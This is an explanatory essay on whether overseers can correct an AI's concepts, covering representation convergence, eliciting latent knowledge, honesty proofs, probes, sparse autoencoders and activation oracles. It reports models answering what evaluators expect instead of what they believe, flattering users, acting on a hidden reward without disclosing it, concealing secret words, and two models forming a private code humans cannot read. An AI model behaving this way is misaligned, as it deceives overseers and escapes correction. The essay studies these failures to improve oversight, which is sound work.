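*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that a model's size can inflate similarity scores. On some measures, models that use longer lists of numbers look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, measured how much similarity remained by chance, and counted only similarity above that level.

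Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. Its scores correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction, but only at 0.45 afterwards. For the overlap between items' nearest neighbours in the two models, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations increasingly match in which things are close to each other, but not in how far apart things are. They called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

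Koepke and colleagues argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a small collection, both models may match a picture of a car with the same other car because nothing more similar is available. With millions of pictures, the vision model may match it with a car in the same pose, while the language model matches it with a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of the same kind of model, such as two language models, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62.

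Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models. Earlier models had agreed more with vision models as their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests rose, but the newest models did not continue this trend. Longer captions increased the agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They compare this with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, as a bat does in a world of echoes.

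Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree partly because some use stricter tests than others. Two models can give every item the same neighbours but at different distances. Finding the same ten neighbours among 15 million items is also a much stricter test than finding them among 1,024, which explains at least part of the fall in overlap. When the number of neighbours compared grows in proportion to the collection, the overlap stays roughly stable.

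Shi and colleagues also question Gröger and colleagues' correction. In one family of language models, applying it to the best match across layers changed the correlation between model size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth, the original upward trend remained. They consider it an open question whether models converge on the overall pattern as well as on neighbours.

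*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) argues that models do share some overall structure, though not exact distances. It compares the shortest network of links connecting all the items in each model, and finds that models converge on these networks too. But Shi and colleagues calculated that about 88 percent of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the networks add little to the evidence from neighbours.

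Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their average similarity on CKA was 0.612, while untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864. The paper concludes that much of the similarity comes from the models' common design, and that the rest is mostly in how they process their input, not how they reason about it. CKA can be high by chance, so the higher score for untrained models does not show that they share more information about the world.

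Even if models really do converge, they might not be converging on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading, that models converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their observations. In the vault example, two models trained on the same footage could agree perfectly because both represent the picture on the screen. The second model's agreement would then give the overseer no more evidence about the diamond than a second sensor fooled by the same trick.

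However, low overlap does not rule out translation. A street map and a diagram of train times show different distances between a city's stations, but anyone can find each station on both. The theorem about natural latents requires only that one variable determines another, not that two minds find the same things similar. Differences in what two parties find similar matter more when they have to guess a new word's meaning from a few examples.

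### Do models share concepts with people?

Comparing two models is easier than comparing a model with a person, because a person's internal states are much harder to measure. Psychologists usually compare people's judgements about words and things, and researchers have given models the same judgement tasks.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 language models on abstract words such as "justice". In one experiment, the models listed four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 words. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and associations with other words. They then checked whether the models connected each word with the same groups as people did.

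The best model's answers had an average correlation of 0.38 with people's, whereas two groups of people would have reached about 0.97. Compared with people, the models produced more word associations and fewer properties about emotions or internal states. The models were also more similar to one another than to people, possibly because they had learned from much of the same text. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

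The models did much better when the researchers asked them to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly each word relates to colour or touch. The best model's correlation with human ratings was within about 0.1 of the correlation between people, and larger models generally did better. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recognise these aspects of a word's meaning but, when answering freely, do not use them as people do.

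So the low score is weaker evidence against shared reference than it seems. Two people can agree about which verdicts were just even if one associates "justice" with a courtroom and the other with an angry crowd. To find out whether a person and a model use a word for the same things, researchers would have to compare the cases each applies it to.

Other measurements are similarly mixed. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared how people and models represented 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "love". Models trained to follow instructions were closer to people, as were models with larger internal representations. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) examined expressions such as sarcasm and slang. Models often gave judgements similar to people's but agreed less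 with people about which expressions resembled which. On that measure, groups of people had correlations of 0.95 or more with each other. In the second of the paper's two studies, the models' correlations with people were between 0.55 and 0.75 for sarcasm and Gen Z slang.

A model that matches people this well on familiar words probably has something that corresponds to "diamond" in ordinary cases. But a diamond and a good replica look alike and belong to the same broad category, so the overseer needs agreement on a fine distinction, and vision and language models agree least on those. All these comparisons also rely on human judgements about words people know or pictures they can see. When people cannot detect a feature, they have no judgements to compare with the model's.

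## Can an overseer correct a misunderstanding about something the overseer cannot observe?

When a two-year-old points at a fox and says "dog", a parent can answer, "No, that's a fox," because the parent sees the fox and where the child is pointing. If the child describes a "dog" from last night's dream, the parent can't tell whether it was a fox.

An overseer corrects a model by rewarding some answers and not others, but can only reward answers that somebody can check. This is enough to teach a model about a diamond that is plainly on its pedestal or plainly missing, but may not be enough when a thief has left a replica in its place. Christiano and colleagues used the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the general problem of training a model to report what it knows, including what people cannot see for themselves.

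### Two reporters with the same score

The vault's predictor forecasts what the camera will show but does not answer questions. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in words. People could train the reporter on cases where a weak AI operates the vault. They could follow everything the weak AI did, and any tampering would be obvious, so they could label the right answers with confidence. The hope is that a reporter trained on these easy cases will also answer honestly in hard ones.

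Suppose the overseer asks, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Two very different reporters would answer perfectly in the easy cases. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator takes only the footage and the planned actions from the predictor and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens in the vault | What a person would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator | Used in training? |
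|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | It is gone | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief takes it and clumsily hangs a photograph of it in front of the camera | It is gone | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief swaps it for a replica without leaving any visible sign | It is there | "Yes" is false, so "No" | "Yes" | No |

The reporters differ only in the last row, which people cannot label correctly. If such a case were included in the training data, the labeller would write "yes", and training would penalise the direct translator for answering correctly.

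A large mismatch between the human and predictor ontologies could make the human simulator easier to learn than the direct translator, even though the predictor has already computed where the diamond is. The direct translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's variables, which gets harder as the ontologies diverge and could take a very complicated set of rules. The human simulator needs a model of how people think, and that stays the same size however strange the predictor becomes.

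### Three proposals and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each proposal by looking for a conceivable predictor, however unlikely, that would defeat it. Such a counterexample shows that the method is not guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator knows what happened and supplies the labels. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. An observer may think of three and miss the one the operator used, so a reporter that copied the observer would get the answer wrong. But a reporter could simulate an ideal observer who checks all hundred. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

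Another proposal penalises the reporter for using late parts of the predictor's calculation. The predictor calculates that the thief takes the diamond before it calculates whether anyone watching will notice, so the penalty should favour the direct translator. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief might still not take it. A reporter that bases its answers on what people will believe can therefore stop earlier in the calculation than an honest one.

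In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the original report, offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in prizes. One prizewinning idea involves a thief who puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched room. Over a series of attempts, the screen goes up faster and faster, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator reports a theft every time, but the human simulator suddenly switches to reporting that all is well once the screen goes up too fast to see. Training could penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

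This fails if the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest translator's answers would change sharply too.

### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl and colleagues represent the problem mathematically as a causal influence diagram, a network in which arrows show what affects what, with separate points for the model's answer and its reward. In their weather example, sunshine affects a station's readings of temperature, rain and wind. The model and its developers observe the readings but not the sunshine. The diagram has no arrow directly from sunshine to the reward because developers cannot base rewards on something they do not observe.

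An answer is truthful if it matches the actual value of the variable in question, Y. It is honest if it gives the value that the model considers most probable. If o is what the model observes, the answer y is honest when

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′,

where the probabilities are the model's own.

A football referee can be honest about what he believes and still be wrong. He may have bad information, as when he relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time and repeats one of their wrong calls. Or he may have a bad model of his linesmen, as when he wrongly suspects that they have taken bribes and overrules a correct call.

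Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide when a model is capable enough and its observations determine the answer. This is encouraging because developers usually cannot see a model's beliefs, so they cannot reward honesty directly, but they could reward true answers instead. In practice, however, they reward answers that match an evaluator's best guess about the truth. Friedl and colleagues call a model that aims to match that guess an evaluation simulator, which generalizes the human simulator by allowing any checking process to take the human's place.

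### What good feedback can guarantee

If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model could learn to predict, then every robustly capable model will be an evaluation simulator. A model is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible average reward in every situation considered.

Suppose a model is rewarded when its answer matches the evaluator's, and it notices a faint mark that people overlook. The mark means there is a 70 percent chance that the stone is a replica. The evaluator misses the mark and says "diamond" 95 percent of the time. The honest answer, "replica", then earns a reward only 5 percent of the time, so the model does best by saying "diamond", which it thinks is probably false. Random slips do not have this effect. An evaluator who always knew the truth but pressed the wrong button 5 percent of the time would say "replica" with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3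 × 0.05 = 0.68, so the honest answer would still earn a reward more often than "diamond".

The result applies to ideal models. A real model might never learn a rare mistake, especially if the mistake had little effect on the reward. The proof also assumes that answers affect nothing except the reward, but people would use the vault's answers to decide what to do.

Careful developers might avoid such mistakes by asking only easy questions, but the model could still learn the wrong concept. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels computer code as correct or faulty and is right every time. "Correct" and "what the engineer would call correct" then apply to the same code throughout training. They stop matching when the model later sees code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not favor any one model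 over others that also perform perfectly in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator, even though all the feedback was right.

Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two models if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either one. They do not say how likely each is, so they conclude only that the method might produce the worse model. That conclusion is close to the assumption, but the proof also shows that perfect feedback does not remove the risk.

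It leaves room for methods that are not indifferent between solutions. Some would examine the model's internal states as well as its answers, and others would favour some solutions over others, as the penalties in the 2021 report were meant to do. Ordinary training already favours some solutions. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first. That would help if honest translation were simpler than simulating people, but nobody knows whether it is.

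Developers can also make some hidden things checkable. An overseer could open the vault on random nights, have a jeweller test the stone, and reward the model only for its answers on those nights. If the model could not predict the inspections, answering "yes" about a replica would lower its reward. These inspections could correct the model about any replica a jeweller can detect, but not about one that passes every test people have.

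### Dishonest, or answering a different question?

Both results in Friedl and colleagues' paper assume that the developers and the model have the same variables, and that every question clearly names one of them. Without that assumption, a model can give a false answer without being dishonest.

Suppose a thief swaps the diamond in a vault for a replica, and an overseer asks two models whether the diamond is still there. One model uses "diamond" for the patch in the camera image, so it answers "yes". The other uses "diamond" for the stone and has inferred that the stone is gone, but answers "yes" because that is what people would conclude. The overseer gets the same answer from both, but only the second model is hiding something, because the first has honestly answered a question the overseer did not ask.

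The two models need different corrections. An overseer could help the first by explaining the word, or by showing it replicas and saying that they are not diamonds. Explaining the word would not help the second, which already interprets it as the overseer does. Its training would have to change so that it is no longer rewarded more for saying what people expect than for saying what it believes.

An easy question will sometimes reveal which problem the overseer has. If the overseer asks, "If I switch the camera off, will the diamond still be there?", the model that uses "diamond" to mean the patch will answer "no", an obvious mistake, while the model that says what people expect will answer "yes". Ordinary conversation can therefore expose some misunderstandings, as Jones's question about the train did.

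Rewarding a model's answers can correct a misunderstanding only if the misunderstanding leads to visible mistakes. A model might take "diamond" to mean "whatever a person with this evidence would call a diamond". If it answered honestly on that understanding, it would say the same as a human simulator about every stone in the vault. The overseer could not tell from its answers whether it had misunderstood the word or was being dishonest, just as Quine's linguist could not tell whether a word meant "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part" by getting speakers to agree to more examples.

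Christiano and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by concentrating on cases where the model understands the question. They suggest that a model understands well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms. For example, it might predict that people would say the diamond was gone if someone had replaced it with glass, even if the picture looked the same. The model then has the information it needs to work out what people mean. If it also knows that a swap has taken place and still reports that the diamond is there, misunderstanding the question is a poor explanation for the false report.

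Current language models would very probably pass this test for "diamond". Passing it shows that the information is somewhere in the model, but the part that answers the overseer's questions might not use it.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a failure of reference that involved no dishonesty. The researchers chose to prefer poems containing the word "sun", but told a model only to judge which of two poems was better. Their method for drawing out the model's judgements without human labels did no better than guessing, because nothing had connected "better" with the word "sun". They could have corrected the misunderstanding with a few labelled examples, since anyone can see whether a poem contains the word. An overseer cannot provide such examples for a feature that nobody can detect.

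### Questions that match nothing in the model

Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty does not apply to questions about a variable that the model does not have. The model has no probabilities for the variable's values, so no answer counts as honest or dishonest.

People deal with a question that assumes something false by rejecting it. If someone asked a modern astronomer where the planet Vulcan is tonight, the honest reply would be that Vulcan doesn't exist. An evaluation simulator trained by astronomers of the 1860s who believed in Vulcan would give a position. A model that had been rewarded only for naming a position might do the same, even if it was not choosing its answers to please anyone.

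The word "diamond" is unlikely to refer to nothing, as "Vulcan" did, because the diamond exists. It is more likely that the human concept only partly matches what the AI represents. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. If someone asked it whether voters trusted a new party, it would have to translate between its concepts and ours, and several translations might fit equally well. An honest model could answer when those translations agreed and report the disagreement when they didn't.

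Overseers could also try to adopt the model's ontology. Christiano and colleagues consider a method that searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the best picture might contain nothing like "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could forecast the camera's footage but could no longer label whether the diamond was there.

They compare this with receiving the code of a simulation that contains us. We might eventually find the parts that correspond to ourselves and our surroundings, and the right match might be obvious once we had it. They want a description of how people could recognise the right match in any such case, but they do not have one.

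### Does correction carry over to cases nobody can check?

Developers need not solve every case in theory if training on easy questions reliably works for hard ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that predictable generalisation would remove the need to evaluate hard tasks, but it urges caution about relying on this. To confirm that success on an easy task predicts success on a hard one, developers would need some way to evaluate the hard one.

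Researchers get round this by choosing questions they can answer and hiding the answers from the training method. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high.

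They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. They measured how often a probe ranked a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe that followed Bob's mistakes would have scored 0.53, and one with full access to what the model knew would have scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, closing 75 percent of the gap. It closed 89 percent when the questions with Bob were no harder than those used in training.

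So the models still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones. But the probes read those answers without correcting the models' outputs. The questions were also about things like sums and capital cities, for which people and models already share concepts. Later results with probes are less consistent. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on arithmetic worked very well on simple facts but failed on harder tasks. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lying scored only about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements.

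One reason for such failures is that a method can learn the wrong feature. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how well methods choose the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. Some of the methods learn from easy labelled questions, and others use no labels. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Changing a solution's punctuation or tense affected accuracy much less.

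In another test, the methods had to label public statements, including politicians', as factually correct or incorrect. Almost all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. They were prompted to label one feature and labelled another, much as a listener might take "tarn" to mean the jug's colour.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths problems with political value judgements, which have no factual answer, and none of the methods gave much lower confidence for the value judgements than for the maths. The researchers used Llama 3.1 models from 2024 and did not let them reason before answering, so stronger models may do better. Still, on a real question that nobody could check, these mistakes would have gone unnoticed, which is the silent failure the researchers warn about.

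An overseer who knows the truth but not the model's beliefs could reward a false confession, because a model that sincerely believes its answer is not being honest when it calls the answer false. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), training models to admit when they had just given a false answer made them more honest in other situations. The benefit largely disappeared when the training used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong and rewarded it for admitting the errors. Much of the benefit returned, though not all, when the admissions matched what the model itself believed.

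### Describing a better evaluator

People who cannot give perfect feedback can still tell the model how the feedback is flawed. Harris and colleagues add a description of the evaluator to every training example. When they later use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any described in training, hoping the model will behave accordingly.

In one experiment, a small model was trained on political articles, each labelled as progressive or conservative. When asked for unbiased writing, it gave even-handed responses in 64.8 percent of cases, compared with 49.8 percent for a model trained on the same articles without labels. Shuffling the labels removed the benefit. The original model had scored 82.0 percent before this training, so accurate labels prevented just under half of the decline. The responses were graded by an AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the articles.

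Another experiment dealt with flattery. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to say whether it was right. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how easily the evaluator was swayed. The prompt described the evaluator in these terms. The researchers then tested the model with an evaluator who could not be swayed. The model accepted wrong answers 21.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without the descriptions. The method worked in six of the nine training runs and failed in the other three.

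These results are promising for such a simple method, but a perfect evaluator is easy to imagine for addition. Several entrants in the 2022 contest had proposed training on a series of better and better evaluators and extrapolating to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that a model might learn to simulate an evaluator who was better than any in training but still fallible. If each example were labeled with a rating of the evaluator's quality, the model might behave badly when given a rating that could never have occurred in training. In the vault example, a model might take "a perfect evaluator" to mean a very attentive person watching the same camera, who would also miss the replica.

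### Allowing for what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest correcting for the evaluator's mistake instead. They use the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave it good marks when it was only in front of the ball. If developers know that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the good mark as praise for grasping and train the robot to do that.

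In their theory, a person values each feature of a situation by some amount r. Let b be how strongly the person believes a feature is present, and a how strongly it really is present. With two features,

feedback = b₁r₁ + b₂r₂, and
true value = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂.

Suppose grasping is the only feature that matters, and the evaluator is sure that the hand has grasped the ball (b = 1) and gives a mark of 1. Then the value of grasping, r, must be 1. Since the hand has not actually grasped the ball (a = 0), its behavior has a true value of 0. With more features, one mark is not enough. If an evaluator always believes that the hand has both grasped and lifted the ball, we can work out only the combined value of grasping and lifting from the marks. Lang and Forré prove that this uncertainty disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough from one observation to another.

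This approach uses the human simulator's ability to predict what people will conclude to help work out what their feedback was about. The work is theoretical and includes no experiments. The approach also requires knowing which features are actually present. Developers can look that up in a simulation of a robot hand, but in the vault the overseer is trying to find it out.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody has a full list of the features people think in. They show that a model's features can be used instead if each human feature is a weighted sum of the model's features and this linear translation also fits what people believe about their observations. The overseer would not need to know every feature in advance, but the model would need features that could be combined to represent "diamond".

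## Can interpretability let overseers refer to features inside a model?

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, so an overseer who can't tell them apart by asking questions might look at how they compute their answers. Interpretability is the practice of explaining what AI systems do in terms people can understand. It gives an overseer a kind of access that people don't have to each other. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that researchers can read every number a language model computes, change some of them, and run the model again from the same starting point.

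A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. There are thousands for each fragment of text, and most mean nothing to a person who reads them one by one. To refer to a feature inside the model, an overseer has to find a pattern in the activations and then work out how that pattern relates to the world.

### A state of the model and what it represents

An overseer can pick out a state of the model precisely, for example as "the activations at layer 18 for the last word". This leaves less room for misunderstanding than pointing with a finger. But the overseer usually wants to refer to what the state represents, such as the diamond. This is deferred ostension again, and it works only if the state is connected to the diamond, just as a driver can point at a fuel gauge to indicate the petrol only if the gauge is connected to the tank.

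*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes two kinds of evidence about what a state represents. One is information, or what the state varies with. If a pattern appears whenever the input shows a cat, it may represent cats. The other is use, or how the state affects later processing. If strengthening the pattern makes the model talk about cats, that also suggests it represents cats. Information works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open, so many philosophers now rely on both.

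Chalmers also argues that overseers need to find more than a model's concepts. Suppose an overseer finds that patterns for "diamond" and "gone" are both active in the vault's predictor. The predictor might represent that the diamond is gone or that it is not gone. Even if the overseer knew which, the thought could be a prediction, a goal or only a supposition. Chalmers calls the whole thought a proposition and the model's relation to it an attitude, and thinks an overseer needs to know both.

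What a state represents may also depend on things outside the model. Two identical predictors could have identical activations while one is connected to a real vault and the other to a computer simulation of one. On the view that Putnam's Twin Earth example supports, only the first represents a real diamond. Chalmers suggests that interpreters could either take the surroundings into account or use a description that does not depend on them. For instance, "the clear liquid around here" can often replace "water".

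### Starting from a word: probes

An overseer who already has a word for a feature can train a probe, or simple classifier, to recognise it. A common type multiplies each activation h by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ.

A probe's weights define one direction in which a model's activations can vary. If the activations score high enough along that direction, the probe classifies the feature as present. The overseer supplies the label by deciding which training examples count as positive.

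Chalmers describes a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello. They then trained probes to detect facts about the board from the network's activations, such as whether there was a black piece on e4. The probes worked, but the network might not have been using the information they detected. So the researchers replaced the activation pattern for a black piece on e4 with the pattern for a white one. The network then chose moves that suited a board with a white piece there, which is good evidence that the pattern represented the piece.

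A probe's label is much harder to check when it refers to truth than when it refers to an Othello board, which anyone can look at. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss probes that told true statements from false ones with over 80 percent accuracy. The statements included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none contained "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40 and 60 percent, even after the probes had received some training on other negated sentences. The probes had therefore learned to recognise something other than truth.

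Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief. The state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on questions the model should be able to answer, the state usually matches the truth.
- Coherence: the beliefs that researchers read from the state are consistent with each other and do not change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
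- Use: the model relies on the state in producing its output, so changing the state changes the output in a suitable way.

Coherence is useful for hidden features because an overseer can test it without knowing the answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model should not believe both. In the vault, the probabilities that a probe gives for "the diamond is there" and "the diamond is not there" should add up to 1. But a probe that tracked what a person watching the camera would conclude would pass this test too. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that coherence alone is too weak, because a state that tracks what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

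Testing how the predictor uses a pattern could show whether the pattern represents the diamond or its picture. Suppose the predictor forecasts the readings of a heat probe as well as the camera's footage. People leave the real diamond on its pedestal, hide the pedestal behind a photograph of the diamond, and replace the pattern they have labelled "diamond present" in the predictor with the pattern for "absent". If the pattern represents the diamond, the heat probe forecast should change but the camera forecast should not, since the photograph still blocks the view. If the pattern represents the picture, the camera forecast should change.

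This test would show how the pattern behaves in a situation that people have staged. The pattern might behave differently when a thief uses a trick they haven't thought of. The test also assumes that the model has a single pattern for the diamond. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence that models don't represent truth uniformly, since one experiment found different directions for truth in positive and negative statements about cities.

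### Starting from a pattern: sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead starts with the activations and produces a list of patterns that people can try to name afterwards. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few patterns at a time:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Training keeps almost all the f values at zero, so any one input activates only a few directions.

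Chalmers discusses the best-known example, a 2024 study in which Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million patterns, of which only about 100 were active at once. One pattern responded most strongly to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified it, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge. The pattern's triggers and its effect on Claude's output both support the label "Golden Gate Bridge", though other bridges could activate the pattern too.

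Because there are millions of patterns, another AI model usually writes such labels after looking at the inputs that activate each pattern. Just under half of the patterns in Claude seemed to have an understandable meaning, as judged by Claude itself. A label can also fit every example and still name the wrong kind of thing. Researchers gave the label "sycophancy" to a pattern that was active when Claude flattered people. Chalmers points out that a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept. The pattern may therefore be part of how Claude flatters people without representing flattery.

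An overseer can check for a wrong label by looking for inputs that fit the label but do not activate the pattern, or by amplifying the pattern and seeing whether the effect fits the label. Suppose the inputs that most strongly activate a pattern labelled "diamond" all show gems in shop windows. The overseer could test the pattern on pictures of uncut diamonds and of watches in shop windows to see whether it responds to diamonds or to window displays.

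### Asking a second model

A probe gives a score and an autoencoder gives a list of patterns, but asking a question in ordinary language would be easier. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to answer such questions. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that has learned to take another model's activations as input. The overseer picks out a state by choosing which activations to give the oracle, which then labels it.

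In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had trained to play a game like Taboo. Each model gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never said it. The test went as follows:

1. The researchers gave the model a prompt that did not contain the secret word and recorded its activations.
2. They inserted the activations into the oracle's prompt at places marked with a placeholder. At each one, they added the recorded activations v to the oracle's own activations h, after scaling v to the same length as h:

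   h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|.

3. They asked the oracle for the secret word and checked its answer.

The oracle produced the right word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool for reading activations. The oracle's training included no activations from a model trained to keep a secret. It consisted of about a million examples of simpler tasks, such as describing a model's instructions, judging whether a text was positive, and predicting the words before or after a given passage.

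With 21 percent accuracy, the oracle was usually wrong, and its wrong answers contained no sign of doubt. The researchers could recognize these errors in the Taboo test because they knew the secret word, but an overseer with a real question would see only a fluent answer.

A later paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, found that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles made up details when pressed to be specific. Many apparent successes had a simpler explanation, called text inversion. Activations carry a lot of information about the text the model has just read, so an oracle can reconstruct that text and answer from it. Anyone who had read the text could answer the same way, so the answer doesn't show how the model interpreted it.

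Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to correct this with better training questions. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the activations. With this and other changes, the oracle's overall score on their tests rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. Its answers became noticeably less vague, but it still often invented things.

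Bauer and colleagues also found a simple way to catch some of the oracle's invented answers. On a secret-word test, 46.6 percent of its answers were right. When they asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, 94.3 percent of the kept answers were right, but they discarded about four answers in five. Repeating the question can expose random guesses, but not a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

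The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Some oracles tend to answer "no" to any yes-or-no question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then asking again with the two options reversed and averaging the results to guard against this kind of bias.

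If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, the concept may still be present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present from whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle with a blind spot for tampering could describe the vault fluently without mentioning the tampering that the overseer needed to know about.

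### Checking a description by rebuilding the activations

The training methods above need examples for which people already know the right answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do most of the training without them. One model turns activations h into a written description z, and a second model uses only the description to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training rewards both for making the average of

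|h − ĥ|²

as small as possible. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should suffer. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions helped explain a fault in an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the message mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

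The researchers could also test a description by editing it. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the description had probably captured something the model was using. But the model's behaviour in this test depended on small details, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

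A description can allow good reconstruction even if people can't understand it. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The two models had in effect developed a private code that let one refer to features for the other but not for human readers. The researchers prevented this by training both models on ordinary written summaries first. They later checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse.

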